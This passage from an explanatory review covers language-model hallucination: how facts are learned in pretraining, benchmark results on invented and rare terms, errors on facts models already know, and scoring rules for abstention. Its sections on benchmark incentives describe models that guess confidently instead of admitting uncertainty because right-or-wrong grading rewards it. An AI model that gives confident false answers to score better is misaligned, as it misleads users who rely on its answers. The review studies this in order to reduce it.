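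In OLMo-7B, by contrast, Hakimi and colleagues found that both kinds of component increased together. Heads that contributed to the answers for a whole relation rose from 8 to 78, and heads that contributed only to particular facts rose from 11 to 99. They classified heads by when they were active, not by which answers they favoured, so a head in the first group need not make every plausible answer more likely. Their first checkpoint came after 20 billion tokens, which may be too late to show how this learning began. When Chan and colleagues reran the start of training for the smallest OLMo-2 model, frequency dominated most comparisons within the first 200 steps.

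### Rare subjects in finished models

Outside researchers can count how often a model's training text mentions a fact only if the data are open, and for most finished models they aren't. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) reports how often subjects and answers appeared together in the text that OLMo had processed by each checkpoint. These counts are an imperfect measure of how often the text stated a fact, since France and Paris appear together in many passages that don't mention capitals. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) applies frequencies from Dolma, OLMo's training data, to Llama and Qwen models too, but nobody knows how much those models' training data overlap with Dolma.

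Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, worked around this by choosing topics that the web covers to different degrees. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models for S&P 500 stock prices, NBA game scores and winning lottery numbers, all from 2002 to 2024, and also had the models judge whether a proposed answer was correct.

For the least covered facts, the models could neither produce nor recognise the answer. With somewhat more coverage they could recognise it but not produce it, and with enough coverage they could do both. Stock prices reached the last stage at earlier dates than basketball scores, and lottery numbers never fully reached it. A lottery draw is also harder to reproduce because it consists of several numbers, however often the web mentions it.

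A controlled experiment supports the same order. Davidson and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 150 invented facts, each worded in ten ways. The models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, and this gap did not appear in the training loss.

A small preference for the right answer could have this effect. Suppose a model gives Maria Lind's true birthplace a probability of 5% and divides the rest equally among the other 99 cities, at just under 1% each. A sampled answer would be wrong 95% of the time. But the true city would be about five times as likely as any other, so it would score higher in a comparison with any wrong city. A wrong answer therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing about the person.

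*How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different experiment. Training on a few hundred wrong answers improved a model's accuracy far more than training on thousands of correct ones. The wrong answers could hardly have taught the model the missing facts, so the paper infers that the model already had the knowledge, but the probability it gave to other plausible answers hid it. The result comes from a restricted domain, and the method is better suited to judging proposed answers than to writing text.

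### Questions about things that don't exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) tested what fully trained models do when there is no fact to recall. They generated 62,411 terms and names by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry" and "Battle for Wagner", and discarded any that appeared in Dolma's 2.3 trillion tokens. They then asked the models whether each thing exists, what it means, and when or where it originated. Another language model judged the replies, counting any that didn't abstain as a hallucination.

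On the full set, hallucination rates for six open models ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. The average was 16.2% for questions about whether something existed and 33.4% for questions about its meaning. The table gives results on smaller subsets for some of the 21 models tested.

| Model | Does this term exist? | What does this term mean? | Where did this named thing originate or take place? |
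|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 10.9% | 50.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2% | 8.0% | 16.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8% | 13.7% | 43.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 85.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 36.2% |

GPT-OSS almost always answered no when asked directly whether an invented term existed, yet it gave meanings for more than half of these terms when asked what they meant. The wording of the questions may account for much of this difference, because "Does the term actually exist?" suggests that it might not, while "What does it mean?" presupposes that it does. The largest Llama and Qwen models did worse than smaller ones on most questions. This doesn't show that adding parameters causes hallucination, because the models may also differ in their later training.

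Jung and Gonen also asked models about real things that occur at most 15 times in Dolma and others that occur at least 500 times. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and data set, the abstention rate for invented things correlated at 0.76 with the rate for rare things, but only at 0.32 with the rate for common ones. So models respond to a rare name much as they do to one that doesn't exist. Slow learning, missing facts and limited storage would all predict this.

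The benchmark doesn't analyse the content of the wrong answers. A test for relation-only prediction would have to compare the invented dates and places with those of real festivals or battles. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 replies in which a model had abstained, and 17% still contained a false claim about something related.

### Errors about facts the model knows

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes a test in which a model that answers wrongly often knows the facts it needed. Each of the 2,925 questions gives a biographical description that fits two similar scientists, then adds one fact that rules out one of them. Along with the question, the model sees only the two scientists' names, and it has to choose one. Separate questions check whether it knows the deciding facts about each scientist.

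Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made the fewest errors, at 2.5%, and DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning made the most, at 37.2%. Gemini also helped to write the questions, which may have given it an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.6's error rate fell from 23.9% with little reasoning to 6.2% with more, but GPT-5.2's fell only from 11.8% to 10.3%. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, six of the eight configurations made no errors.

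In the run with little reasoning, Claude answered both check questions correctly in 61% of the cases where it then chose the wrong scientist, so it had the relevant facts but didn't use them. The paper attributes such errors to associations that are more frequent in pre-training than the one the question requires. Its everyday example is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models answer that you should walk, presumably because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%.

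These errors differ from guesses on the plateau because the model has already learned the individual facts. The scientists' fame doesn't explain the errors either, so the paper suggests that they come from particular associations, such as those between a person and an institution or award. This explanation is untested because the paper couldn't measure how often those associations occurred in the models' training data.

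### Why guessing survives later training

After pre-training, companies train their models further to make them more useful. This post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know", and the results on invented terms suggest that it often does. Kalai and colleagues argue that popular benchmarks discourage this answer. Nine of the ten they examined grade answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit.

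Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess never scores lower than an abstention, and it scores higher on average if it has any chance of being right. On 1,000 questions about strangers' birthplaces, the 100-city model would score 0 points by abstaining and about 10 by guessing, since its roughly 990 wrong answers would lose no points.

Kalai and colleagues propose that each question should state a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1−t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

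p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is greater than t, so a model should answer when its confidence exceeds the threshold and otherwise abstain.

| Threshold t | Cost of an error | Expected score at p = 1% | At p = 60% | At p = 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.98 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.96 | −0.60 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.90 | −3.00 | 0.50 |

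(The paper gives the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some school exams already deduct points for wrong answers. The proposal is new mainly in stating the threshold in the instructions and applying the rule to established benchmarks, such as the programming test SWE-bench. A separate hallucination test would have less influence if most other tests still rewarded guessing. Any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but stating it lets one model do well at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers.

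The rule helps only if the model's confidence is informative. Suppose a model assigns 90% probability to an arbitrary city for each stranger. At a threshold of 0.75, its expected gain based on those probabilities would be 0.6 points per answer, so it would answer every question, but it would lose almost 3 points per answer on average. Penalties could still improve such a model if its developers trained it on them, as Kang and colleagues did in their exam experiments.

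The scoring argument shows what an ideal test-taker would do. How much it explains about commercial models depends on how strongly their developers optimise for these benchmarks, which outsiders can't easily determine. It is also hard to test the theorems about calibration on finished models, because post-training can worsen a model's calibration, as it did GPT-4's. A low hallucination rate after post-training therefore wouldn't contradict the theorems.

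### Error and abstention in 2026

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) is a benchmark of 6,000 questions on 42 topics that penalises wrong answers. Its index runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is right as often as it is wrong scores 0. At its launch in November 2025, all but three of the models tested were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly.

By April 2026, Artificial Analysis had reported an index of 33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, 26 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20 for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 57%. If the index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, GPT-5.5 got about 37% of the questions wrong and abstained or gave a partial answer on the remaining 6%. So when it didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer about 86% of the time.

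Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a higher index, with an accuracy of at most 56%. By the same calculation, it was wrong on no more than about 23% of the questions and did not fully answer at least 21%. Two models with similar accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how often they give false answers.

The questions are specialised and hard, so these percentages don't represent ordinary use. They also can't be compared with scores from version 1.1, which Artificial Analysis introduced in October 2026. That version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower on it even though they haven't changed.
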